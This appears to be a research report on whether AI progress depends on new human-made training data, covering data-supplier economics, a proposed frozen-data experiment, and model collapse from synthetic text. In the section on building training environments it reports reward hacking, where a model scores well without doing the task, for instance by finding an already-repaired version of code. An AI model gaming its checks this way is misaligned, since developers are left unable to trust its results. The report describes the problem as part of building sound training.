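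In the Cobb-Douglas case, there is no useful data without human data, but a fixed amount of human data does not cap the total amount of useful data. Each tenfold increase in AI-made data still multiplies that total by almost eight. An input can therefore be indispensable without limiting growth. Proof that training fails without any human data would rule out perfect substitution, but it would not show that a shortage of human data would hold progress back.

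The effect of a cut-off on $H$ depends on how well stored data keeps its value. If the data keeps all its value, $H$ is the developer's archive and stays at 1 after new human data stops. If the data goes stale, $H$ falls. Suppose that each year after the cut-off, $H$ halves and AI-made data grows tenfold. In the Cobb-Douglas case, useful data grows 7.4-fold a year instead of 7.9-fold, a difference the developer might not notice. With strong complements, useful data rises from 1 to about 3.4 in the first year, then falls to 2.4, 1.2 and, by the fourth year, 0.6. Someone who looked only at the first year would conclude that the developer was doing fine without new human data.

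It is also hard to tell from today's training which case is closest to the truth, because at the starting point a 1% cut in human data reduces useful data by about 0.1% in all three. Forethought mentions that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human data. This is weak evidence against perfect substitution, since the human data could simply be better, page for page. A mixture that beat both purely synthetic data and the same amount of purely human data would be stronger evidence.

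### What economists assume about data and what they can measure

In Cunningham and colleagues' models, better algorithms and more training compute make AI systems more capable, and these systems then help find better algorithms. When the models include data, it helps find algorithms only by making the systems more capable. The models don't separate human data from AI-made data, so they can't be used to predict which kind would run short.

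Their rough estimate of whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration has no number for data. They multiply three quantities, and self-sustaining acceleration requires the product to exceed 1:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort increases when AI systems become more capable, which is the least certain
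- how much more capable AI systems become when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% or less since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

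The 6.5 comes from comparing the scores of models that developers trained with different amounts of compute. But the models with more compute presumably also had more and better human data, so some of the improvement may come from the data. If capability responded only half as strongly once human data stopped growing, the required increase in research productivity would double to about 31%. The half is only an example to show how the result of a cut-off test would enter the calculation.

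Cunningham and colleagues cite arguments for and against data becoming a bottleneck. Ho and colleagues hold that most progress in algorithms lets developers get more out of the same data, which suggests that data won't run short. Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, from better filtering of web text to heavy spending on post-training data. If Millidge is right, freezing all data would also freeze much of what the models include under better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering gives a one-time boost, while post-training data might be easier to expand and automate. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, lists data among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but it doesn't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming.

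A fuller version of the model includes money. More capable AI systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more data, which makes the next systems more capable. In this version, data accumulates in proportion to output, so 10% more output means data arrives 10% faster. That assumption seems reasonable for chat logs, which grow with the number of users. It is less convincing for demonstrations by specialist lawyers, because doubling a developer's revenue doesn't double the number of specialist lawyers. Holding human data to a fixed yearly amount would break this part of the loop, and any remaining acceleration would have to come from elsewhere.

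Knowing how much AI companies spend on data would help, but Cunningham and colleagues find "minimal existing estimates" of this. They suggest that the companies publish the figure, or that someone estimate part of it from the accounts of data providers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

A series of such figures would be more informative than a single one. If a company buys its inputs as cheaply as it can, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of that input. In the example above, human data starts at 10% of data spending in all three cases. After AI-made data has grown 1,000-fold, human data's share is still 10% in the Cobb-Douglas case, but it has risen to 99% with strong complements and fallen to about 0.01% with perfect substitutes. If the human share kept rising as AI-made data became abundant, that would suggest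 people were becoming the bottleneck. This inference depends on the company's judgment, because its spending reflects what it believes each kind of data is worth.

### An experiment with frozen data

A developer could test this directly by training two lines of models side by side. One line would get no human data created after a chosen date, including web text, ratings, demonstrations, rubrics and human-built training environments. The control line would keep getting new human data at the usual rate. Both lines would have the same compute for training and experiments, and could use as much AI-generated data as that compute allowed them to make. The developer would then compare how much each line improved per unit of compute over several generations.

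The hardest part would be keeping new human data out of the frozen line. If its synthetic data came from the newest model in the control line, that model would pass on what it had learned from this year's lawyers. The frozen line would need its own AI teachers, judges and research agents, all from before the cut-off or from within the line. The developer would also have to decide whether the two lines could share discoveries. If they did, the experiment would measure only how human data affects the models directly. Keeping discoveries separate would also capture the slower research caused by weaker AI researchers, which is closer to the question about automation.

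The developer could compare the two lines by the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, a measure that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose. They warn that this measure alone can't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs. The control line solves most of this problem, because the developer deliberately varies only the new human data. Suppose the compute needed to reach the same score halves each year in the control line, a twofold gain, while the frozen line has a 1.7-fold gain. These gains compound, so it makes sense to compare them in doublings. The frozen line achieves about 0.77 of a doubling for each one in the control line, so its progress is 23% slower, just within Cotra's threshold.

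Chan, Padarath and colleagues also note that the compute needed to reach 50% on a benchmark can fall while the best achievable score stays at 75%. The frozen line might keep up on efficiency but have a lower best score, so the developer should report the best scores too. A small trial also might not predict the results of a large one. They cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. Human data might likewise become more or less important as models get larger.

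People would still have to write the final tests and judge some of the answers for both lines, because an AI judge from the frozen line might share its models' mistakes and miss them. This wouldn't spoil the experiment as long as none of those judgments were used to train either line.

The test needs several generations because a line that relies on archived human data can perform well at first. The frozen line could also be slower than the control at every generation but still speed up from one to the next, which would fit Forethought's view that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. A third line with a fixed yearly amount of human data would show whether a small, steady supply was enough.

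All this would be expensive at full scale, where a single training run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues face a similar problem in studying researchers and compute. Their ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of each, and a cheaper one would use AI workers in place of people. The cheapest option they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The same questions would work for human and AI-made data. If managers said that doubling either kind alone would barely help but doubling both would help a lot, that would suggest the two are complements. Managers would have much less basis for guessing the effect of a 1,000-fold increase than the effect of a doubling.

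### Full speed with people still at work

The main objection to this third view is that it measures the wrong thing, because a process can run at full speed and still include human work. A developer might order ratings from 10,000 people so far ahead that waiting for them never delayed its research, but "fully automated" would be an odd description of that research. Conversely, regulation or slow adoption can keep people in jobs after AI systems have caught up with them, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish work that AI systems could do as well as people at the same cost from work that AI systems actually do.

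The reply is that speed is what matters for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether an intelligence explosion is coming needs to know whether people would hold it back, and economists have built models in which growth becomes explosive while people are still working. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ran a simple simulation with fully automated software research but only 5% automation in other sectors, and growth still became infinite within six years. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy that produces data as a by-product of its ordinary activity. Each task generates data mainly about itself, along with some that is useful for other tasks. Even when that economy is heading for full automation, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly in the long run, but growth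 can still be explosive.

The objection is right for anyone interested in jobs or in who gets paid, since they should measure how much human work remains. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* applies the network-adjusted capital share to specific industries. This measure would count the raters' pay as labour whether or not the raters ever delayed anything.

A developer that passes only the fixed-yearly-amount test therefore shouldn't call its research fully automated. It would also need to pass the test with no new human data, and passing would show only that its data supply was automated, since researchers might still be choosing the experiments. If the Cobb-Douglas case were close to the truth and stored data lost half its value each year, the raters could refuse to work and progress would hardly slow. If stored data were useless for the next model, the raters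 would still set no ceiling on progress while they worked, but they could halt it by stopping.

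## How much new human data AI developers still buy, and what it is for

AI developers bought far more new human data in 2026 than in 2025. Much of it comes from suppliers that recruit annotators, organise their work and sell the results. Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment platform, is probably now the largest. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the $614 million came from AI developers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

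Figures for the other big suppliers are less complete. The Information has recent figures for Handshake, a job site for graduates that moved into AI training in 2025. The figures for Surge AI and Scale AI, which are older companies, are less recent. They come from Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026), the technology news summary TBPN Digest (2025), and a Forbes interview cited in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 硅星人Pro. The latest figure for Mercor comes from Sacra, which estimates the revenue of private companies. "Annualized" revenue in the table is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so for companies growing this fast it is well above what they have earned in any actual year.

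| Supplier | Latest revenue | Earlier revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion, annualized, end of October 2026 | $760 million, annualized, end of 2025 | Sacra |
| Handshake (AI training only) | nearly $1 billion, annualized, 2026 | $550 million, annualized, January 2026 | The Information |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion in 2025 | about $1.2 billion in 2024 | Moreau; 硅星人Pro |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | | TBPN Digest |

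The latest figures add up to a little over $6 billion a year. This total is only a rough guide because the figures span almost two years and include some customers that don't develop models. It also leaves out smaller suppliers and everything developers produce in-house.

Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year this way. The estimate is secondhand, since Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Mercor evidently sees room for more sales. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

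Contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which summarizes The Information's reporting in Chinese. Mercor says its average contracted rate is $90 an hour. Advertised rates for specialists can be much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

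Suppliers advertise far more workers than are active in any given week. Surge AI has more than a million labelers and experts, according to Contrary Research, and Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that his company's network has more than five million experts. In May 2026, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*, put Mercor's weekly active contractors at just over 30,000, about 0.6% of Foody's five million, and their combined pay at over $2 million a day. In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) gave the same number of contractors but put their pay at over $4 million a day. Either the average contractor's pay doubled in three months, through longer hours or a shift to more expensive experts, or 30,000 is an old figure that Mercor hasn't updated.

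### From rating answers to writing tests

Data work used to mean simple labelling. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that workers once sorted spam and marked stop signs in photographs for self-driving cars. Workers later labelled preferences. Mercor now recruits people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard, and mathematics olympiad medallists, to write solutions and set the marking criteria.

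凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception because code can be checked automatically. For other kinds of work, developers therefore began paying professionals to write detailed rubrics for, say, a good financial analysis or good advertising copy.

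The workers in these interviews do different jobs in the same process. Some write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics. Some write the ideal answer to a request, and may also have to explain each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for problems that their current model can't solve, so workers have to write requests that it fails. One woman was trying to do this with a dashboard for managing stock, and found it much harder than it sounded.

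That last kind of work goes out of date quickly. Suppliers also can't sell the same customer the same material twice. According to 硅星人Pro, a developer that buys 100,000 items may turn them into 300,000 by varying their form, and once a supplier has covered one branch of law it must move on to another. Some of the spending therefore replaces data that no longer helps improve models, and some extends training to new subjects.

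### How people build a training environment

Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. Developers use most environments to train models by trial and error, though a model's successful attempts can also serve as demonstrations.

硅星人Pro gives an example of what building a training environment involves. A boss asks an assistant to arrange a trip to Shanghai next week, saying only that he wants to see someone there. The model, acting as the assistant, has to find out from old messages whom he means, check his calendar and book the travel. To train it, a supplier needs a working mailbox, calendar and booking system for an imaginary company. When the model sends an email, the rest of the system has to react, and everything must reset before the next attempt. The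 supplier also has to keep hundreds of simultaneous attempts from interfering with one another.

Workers told 凤凰网 that they also create a past for the imaginary company, a stage Mercor calls "world-building". A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers gets its own email accounts and calendars and acts out a business project, such as a mining company deciding whether to move into data centres. The team produces a hundred or more documents, and one worker remembered doing this for 16 hours a day. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, along with rubrics and ideal answers. One of the teams was called management consulting world number 133.

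Next, people have to check that the scoring works. The developers and start-ups that Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might look up a later version that a human had already repaired. Fixing such loopholes takes many rounds. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible. One way to check is to have another person try to solve it without seeing the answer.

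AI systems already do parts of this work. They grade attempts against rubrics, and their trial runs show how hard a task is. They also write code for the imitation websites, although one researcher at an AI developer complained that everyone uses AI to build buggy websites that are useless for training. The people who manage this work find expert time and quality control harder to get than code. The head of Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for testing model security, told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists to hire (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*).

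The prices suggest how much money developers could save with better AI coding. Barber and Denain put the price of a typical website copy at about $20,000, and that of a faithful copy of a complicated product, such as the office messaging service Slack, at about $300,000. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. If a developer buys a $20,000 website copy with 200 tasks at $1,000 each, the total is $220,000. AI that could build the copy for free would save only 9% of that total, but it would save 60% if the developer bought the $300,000 copy with the same tasks. When one environment supports hundreds of tasks, most of the cost may therefore lie in thinking up and checking the tasks.

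An environment costs developers four or five times as much if the supplier agrees not to sell it to anyone else. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and by September 2025 Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

### Data from customers and from other companies' offices

Developers also get new human data from their users. Anthropic trains on users' chats, as mentioned earlier, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from what its users do. Developers sometimes give this material to paid workers. In one project in 凤凰网's report, workers rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English.

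There is a separate market for records of people at work. People in the Chinese data business told 硅星人Pro that a single record of a user's activity could sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan. These prices are in about the same range as those Barber and Denain report for tasks written to order. A friend at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, advised the founder of one profitable app company to stop making products and sell his data instead.

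Suppliers also buy the internal files of bankrupt companies. One supplier, Humanlaya, wants companies that had around 100 people at their peak, because the emails and tickets of a company that size show how its departments worked together. Mercor offers companies still in business a new source of income from their workflow data, after software has masked more than 60 kinds of identifying detail. It makes this offer to the employer, although employees produced the data in the course of their ordinary jobs.

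Developers pay for data like this, but nobody has to do extra work for AI training to produce it. It would count as new human data in a cut-off test but wouldn't add to a count of annotators. It probably can't replace annotators entirely, because old emails show what an employee decided but seldom why. 硅星人Pro reports that suppliers have to bring in experts to add the missing reasons.

### Contractors compared with researchers and computing

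Mercor's figures make it possible to estimate how many full-time workers its contractors amount to. It pays out at least $4 million a day, at an average contracted rate of $90 an hour:

$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000 \text{ dollars a day}}{90 \text{ dollars an hour}} \approx 44{,}400 \text{ hours a day}$$

$$\frac{44{,}400 \times 7 \text{ days}}{40 \text{ hours a week}} \approx 7{,}800 \text{ full-time workers}$$

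Divided among 30,000 contractors, this comes to about ten hours a week each, which is plausible for gig work. The calculation assumes that $4 million is the average across all seven days of the week, which fits Mercor's revenue fairly well. That revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June, according to 茄子, and two-thirds of it is $1.33 billion. Payments of $4 million a day would total $1.46 billion a year if Mercor made them every day, or $1.04 billion if it made them only on weekdays.

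The hourly rate is the weakest part of this estimate. An average of contracted rates may not reflect what the people who work most of the hours are paid, and one advertisement in 凤凰网's report offered copywriters $45 an hour and up. At $45 an hour, the same payments would pay for 15,600 full-time workers. Some contractors also switch off the timer and work unpaid to look faster. The company has also grown since the summer. If Sacra's October estimate is right and contractors still get two-thirds, the payments would cover about 10,700 full-time workers at $90 an hour.

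These workers serve many customers. If one leading developer buys a quarter of Mercor's work for AI developers, that would be about 1,800 full-time workers on the first estimate, more than a research staff of 1,000 but fewer than one of 4,000. The quarter and the staff sizes are assumptions. The developer would probably also buy from Surge AI and others, so contractors could easily rival researchers in total working time. With a staff of 1,000, including the 1,800 contractors in the human workdays would cut OpenAI's ratio of agent to human workdays from 3.1 to about 1.1.

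AI developers appear to spend much less on human data than on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A customer that accounted for a quarter of Mercor's business with developers would pay about $680 million a year at the October rate, less than 4% of that projected spending. Transformer mentions guesses that developers use around 20% of their computing to generate data. If OpenAI used that share of its research computing, it would spend $3.8 billion a year on generating data, more than all of Mercor's customers combined were paying at the October annual rate.

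The costs of data and computing are closer for a single training task. Barber and Denain quote an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing for each task a model trains on. A task that costs $2,000 to write would account for about 45% of the combined cost, and a $200 task for about 8%. A developer has little reason to save a few hundred dollars on a task if a bad one wastes $2,400 of computing.

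### What the spending proves

Companies buy more data only while they expect it to be worth the price, so the growth in spending is good evidence that extra human data still improves models, or at least that several well-informed, competing buyers think so. EconoTimes also describes a result published by Mercor, which trained an open Chinese model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At the usual prices, 1,928 such tasks would cost between about $0.4 million and $3.9 million.

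Mercor compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so its result doesn't show whether the specialists were necessary. To test that, it would have had to train another copy on AI-written tasks at the same total cost. Mercor also sells tasks written by specialists, which gave it a reason to publish a good result. Spending across the market leaves the same question open, because it reflects what a little more human data is worth to a developer that already has plenty. If the supply fell to zero, progress might slow a lot or hardly at all.

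Developers may also spend some of this money to keep up with competitors. If one developer buys 5,000 legal tasks and its model becomes better than the others at contract review, its competitors have good reason to buy legal tasks too. That could be true even if they would all have reached the same level six months later with AI-made data.

Much of this data has little to do with AI research. Developers want models that can do valuable work in law, finance and medicine, and Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the strongest growth in office tasks such as filing expenses and updating customer records. 凤凰网 found an advertisement for experts in the humour of North American teenagers. If these contractors all stopped work, models' ability to review contracts and work with spreadsheets would suffer first, while their ability to design training runs might suffer much less. Developers have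 their own experts in AI research, which Barber and Denain give as one reason why developers build some environments in-house. The effect on AI research would also depend on whether skills learned from office work carry over to it, which the revenue figures don't measure.

### Signs that demand could weaken

凤凰网 reported that conditions were difficult for some workers in this growing market. Katya, a former journalist, joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people were writing rubrics. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. On a later project, she had to do harder work in the same time for $8 an hour less. A retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half.

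None of this is strong evidence that developers need fewer people. Katya had another offer within days of the cancellation, and when contractors couldn't keep up, Mercor replaced them with new recruits. Data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs, according to PYMNTS. The fall in pay, while total payments rose, more likely reflects a large supply of underemployed graduates. Meta did stop working with Mercor in 2026, but because of a security breach.

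Under this pressure, the retail expert began asking chatbots how to write requests they would fail to handle, then had a different chatbot make the result sound more human. Suppliers forbid this but have had limited success catching it. Some of what developers buy as human data is therefore already partly synthetic, and revenue figures overstate the human contribution by an unknown amount.

Buyers have become choosier. Chinese developers now calculate the return on their purchases and run ablations, training a model with and without a dataset to see what difference it makes. 硅星人Pro reports that they have also blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. Yet ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more data from outside suppliers in 2026 than before. An ablation is a small version of the frozen-data experiment, and results from a few hundred ablations would be far better evidence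 of how much difference the data makes than anything in a supplier's accounts.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, could be an example of progress without much outside data. One supplier told 硅星人Pro that Moonshot rarely buys data, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro has the top score on a banking customer-service test on Mercor's website. But the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold Moonshot environments that did a lot to improve an earlier Kimi model. A developer that buys little data may also be using its own staff for data work. Insiders say nine in ten DeepSeek researchers work on data, and 硅星人Pro adds that teams at Chinese developers may label data while they wait for chips.

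Suppliers are preparing to depend less on contractors. In July 2026 Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries for its employees, not counting contractors. The company still maintains that human experts are irreplaceable in fields like law and estimates that leading developers have only 2% to 5% of the data they need, but as a data supplier it has a commercial interest in both claims.

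茄子 reports that Mercor's forecasts for investors show its gross margin rising from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. That would leave at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue for contractors, compared with about 67 cents now. Mercor also expects AI developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If both forecasts came true and the margin were the same for every kind of customer, Mercor's revenue would have to grow from $2 billion a year in June 2026 to more than $8 billion to keep contractors' total pay for AI developers' projects at its current level.

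## Whether machine-written text can replace new human text

Contractors can write rubrics, tasks and demonstrations, but nobody could hire enough of them to write the text for pre-training. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Will we run out of data?* that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That word count is in the same range as Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind most open training sets. Developers therefore rely on text that people wrote for other reasons. If it runs short, only AI models could plausibly write a substitute on that scale.

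### How much human text there is

Villalobos and colleagues first published their estimate in 2022 and revised it in 2024. The revised version starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly

$$250 \text{ billion} \times \frac{7{,}000}{4} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

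Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the median at 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted the estimate down because developers would probably want only 10% to 40% of the text left after removing duplicates, and up because developers could get extra value from that text by training on it several times. This gave a stock worth about 400 trillion tokens.

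The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, which is why the median forecast for using up the stock was 2028, with a full range of 2026 to 2032. Chan and colleagues also give 2028 as the date for a shortage of web text, but they take it from an existing forecast.

Training sets may have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. On the old trend, the largest would have held nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026, but MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on about 34 trillion. That is only one model, and probably not the one with the most data. Other developers have added machine-written text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) mentions Nemotron-CC, a public training set for which models rewrote two trillion tokens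 of web text. It also mentions several recent language models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pre-training.

New human writing hardly affects the forecast of when training text will run out. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the text on the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year, while training sets were growing by 140%. If everyone had stopped writing in 2024, the stock would have run out at most about five months earlier. The main question for pre-training is therefore how far developers can stretch the text they already have.

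### A bell curve that shrinks

The best-known objection to training models on machine-written text is that they get worse with each generation. For example, suppose someone measures the length of 100 supply agreements and fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those lengths most probable. The centre of the curve is the sample's average length, and its variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance from that centre. This distance is never larger than the average squared distance from the true average, so the fitted variance tends to be slightly too small. With $n$ samples, its expected value is $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, or 99% here.

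Now draw 100 made-up lengths from the curve, throw away the real ones and fit a new curve to the made-up ones. The expected variance falls by another 1%. After $t$ rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = 0.99^t\,\sigma^2$$

and after 100 rounds about 37% of the original variance is left. That is an average over many runs, and a few runs in which the curve happens to widen pull it up. In the median run only about 13% is left.

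Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 when every fit uses an unbiased formula, which removes the 1% bias. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out (a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance). The centre also wanders, because each new curve is centred on the last batch of made-up lengths and nothing pulls it back towards the real ones.

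Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. It begins with the loss of rare cases. Suppose one supply agreement in 200 contains an unusual indemnity clause. A sample of 100 agreements has a 61% chance of missing the clause, and a model that can only reproduce clauses from that sample can't bring it back. Later generations of models also lose material that was more common, until the output bears little resemblance to the original.

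Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When they kept none of the original text, later generations did noticeably worse, although they still learned part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

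### What changes when the old text stays

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that discarding the old data causes most of the damage. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, and each generation of models wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. The next model's error rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to the old ones. Having more stories to learn from might have explained part of this difference, so the researchers also tried an all-synthetic set that grew at the same rate. Error still rose, but more slowly than when each new set replaced the last.

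They explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model learns a straight-line rule from noisy examples and then labels the examples for the next model. Call the first model's error one unit. If each new batch replaces the last, every round adds another unit. If all the batches stay, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data. Its noise moves the fitted line by $1/i$ as much, and because the error is squared, the round adds only $1/i^2$ of a unit. The total never exceeds

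$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

An all-synthetic set that grows every round is in between, since each round adds $1/i$.

| Generation | Newest batch only | Growing set, all from the newest model | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that, in linear regression, replacing the data leads to collapse with probability one, while keeping it almost surely prevents collapse. For the bell curve, Turgeman and Tirer proved in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) that if all the data stays, the expected variance never falls by more than a fraction $2/n$ of its true value, where $n$ is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 agreements, it stays above 98% of the true figure, however many made-up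 lengths are added.

The experimental results are slightly more mixed. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested models that generate pictures of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and later pictures lost details such as glasses. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) reports that a small language model of an older design also got worse, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At the standard setting of 1, keeping the old text made training on machine-written text almost harmless. At 0.7, where the writing is more predictable, error rose about 90 times as fast with each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had found no such rise even at 0.3, so the effect may depend on the model's design. It is still a reason to be careful with text from a model set to write predictably.

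### Which case is closer to real training

Keeping the old data is much closer to what developers do than discarding it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the internet's existing text remains after a model is trained, and that the leading developers already have copies of text from before machine-written pages were common. GPT-6 Astra's training data was a mixture of the kind they have in mind.

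Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement about it. Two teams looked at the same chart, in which an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that in practice error won't grow uncontrollably, but that models will lose some rare material, and they don't know how much. That loss could be serious for contract review, because lawyers are often paid to notice unusual clauses.

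How much fresh human text a developer needs depends on whether it wants to avoid getting worse or to keep getting closer to the truth. In the bell-curve case, a frozen archive is enough to avoid getting much worse, but the curve never gets closer to the truth than the first 100 agreements allow. For that, Turgeman and Tirer show that the following sum must grow without limit:

$$\sum_t (\text{real share of batch } t) \times (\text{batch } t \text{ as a share of all data so far})$$

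If the batches are the same size, the second term shrinks roughly as $1/t$. A constant real share of 10%, or even 1%, is enough because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, but a real share that halves every round is not enough. The estimate of the centre improves at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each batch is machine-written. Beyond that, the rate slows as the machine-written share rises. These results hold even if no one knows which samples are real.

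The web may be heading towards that halfway mark. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, it would pass 50% in late 2029. The share is probably already higher among new pages, because the 24% covers the whole web, including pages from before 2022.

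Developers filter web text before training on it, though. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of machine-written text is 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A filter that favours well-connected sites would therefore remove some machine-written text as a side effect. Developers can also look for it directly, as Microsoft AI did, but no detector catches all of it.

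### Four methods, and the human text inside them

Most studies of model collapse have a model generate text freely, then train its successor on the unfiltered output. But developers generally give their models human-written material to work from, and how much of it remains in the output depends on the method.

Filtering still depends entirely on human text. A model scores web pages that people wrote, and the developer trains on the best ones. Filtering can improve the trained model a lot, but it uses up the supply of human text faster because most pages are rejected.

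Rephrasing changes a text's wording but keeps most of its content. A model might turn a rambling forum answer about indemnities into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The legal knowledge still comes from the person who wrote the answer, although the model may add mistakes or fill gaps from what it has learned elsewhere.

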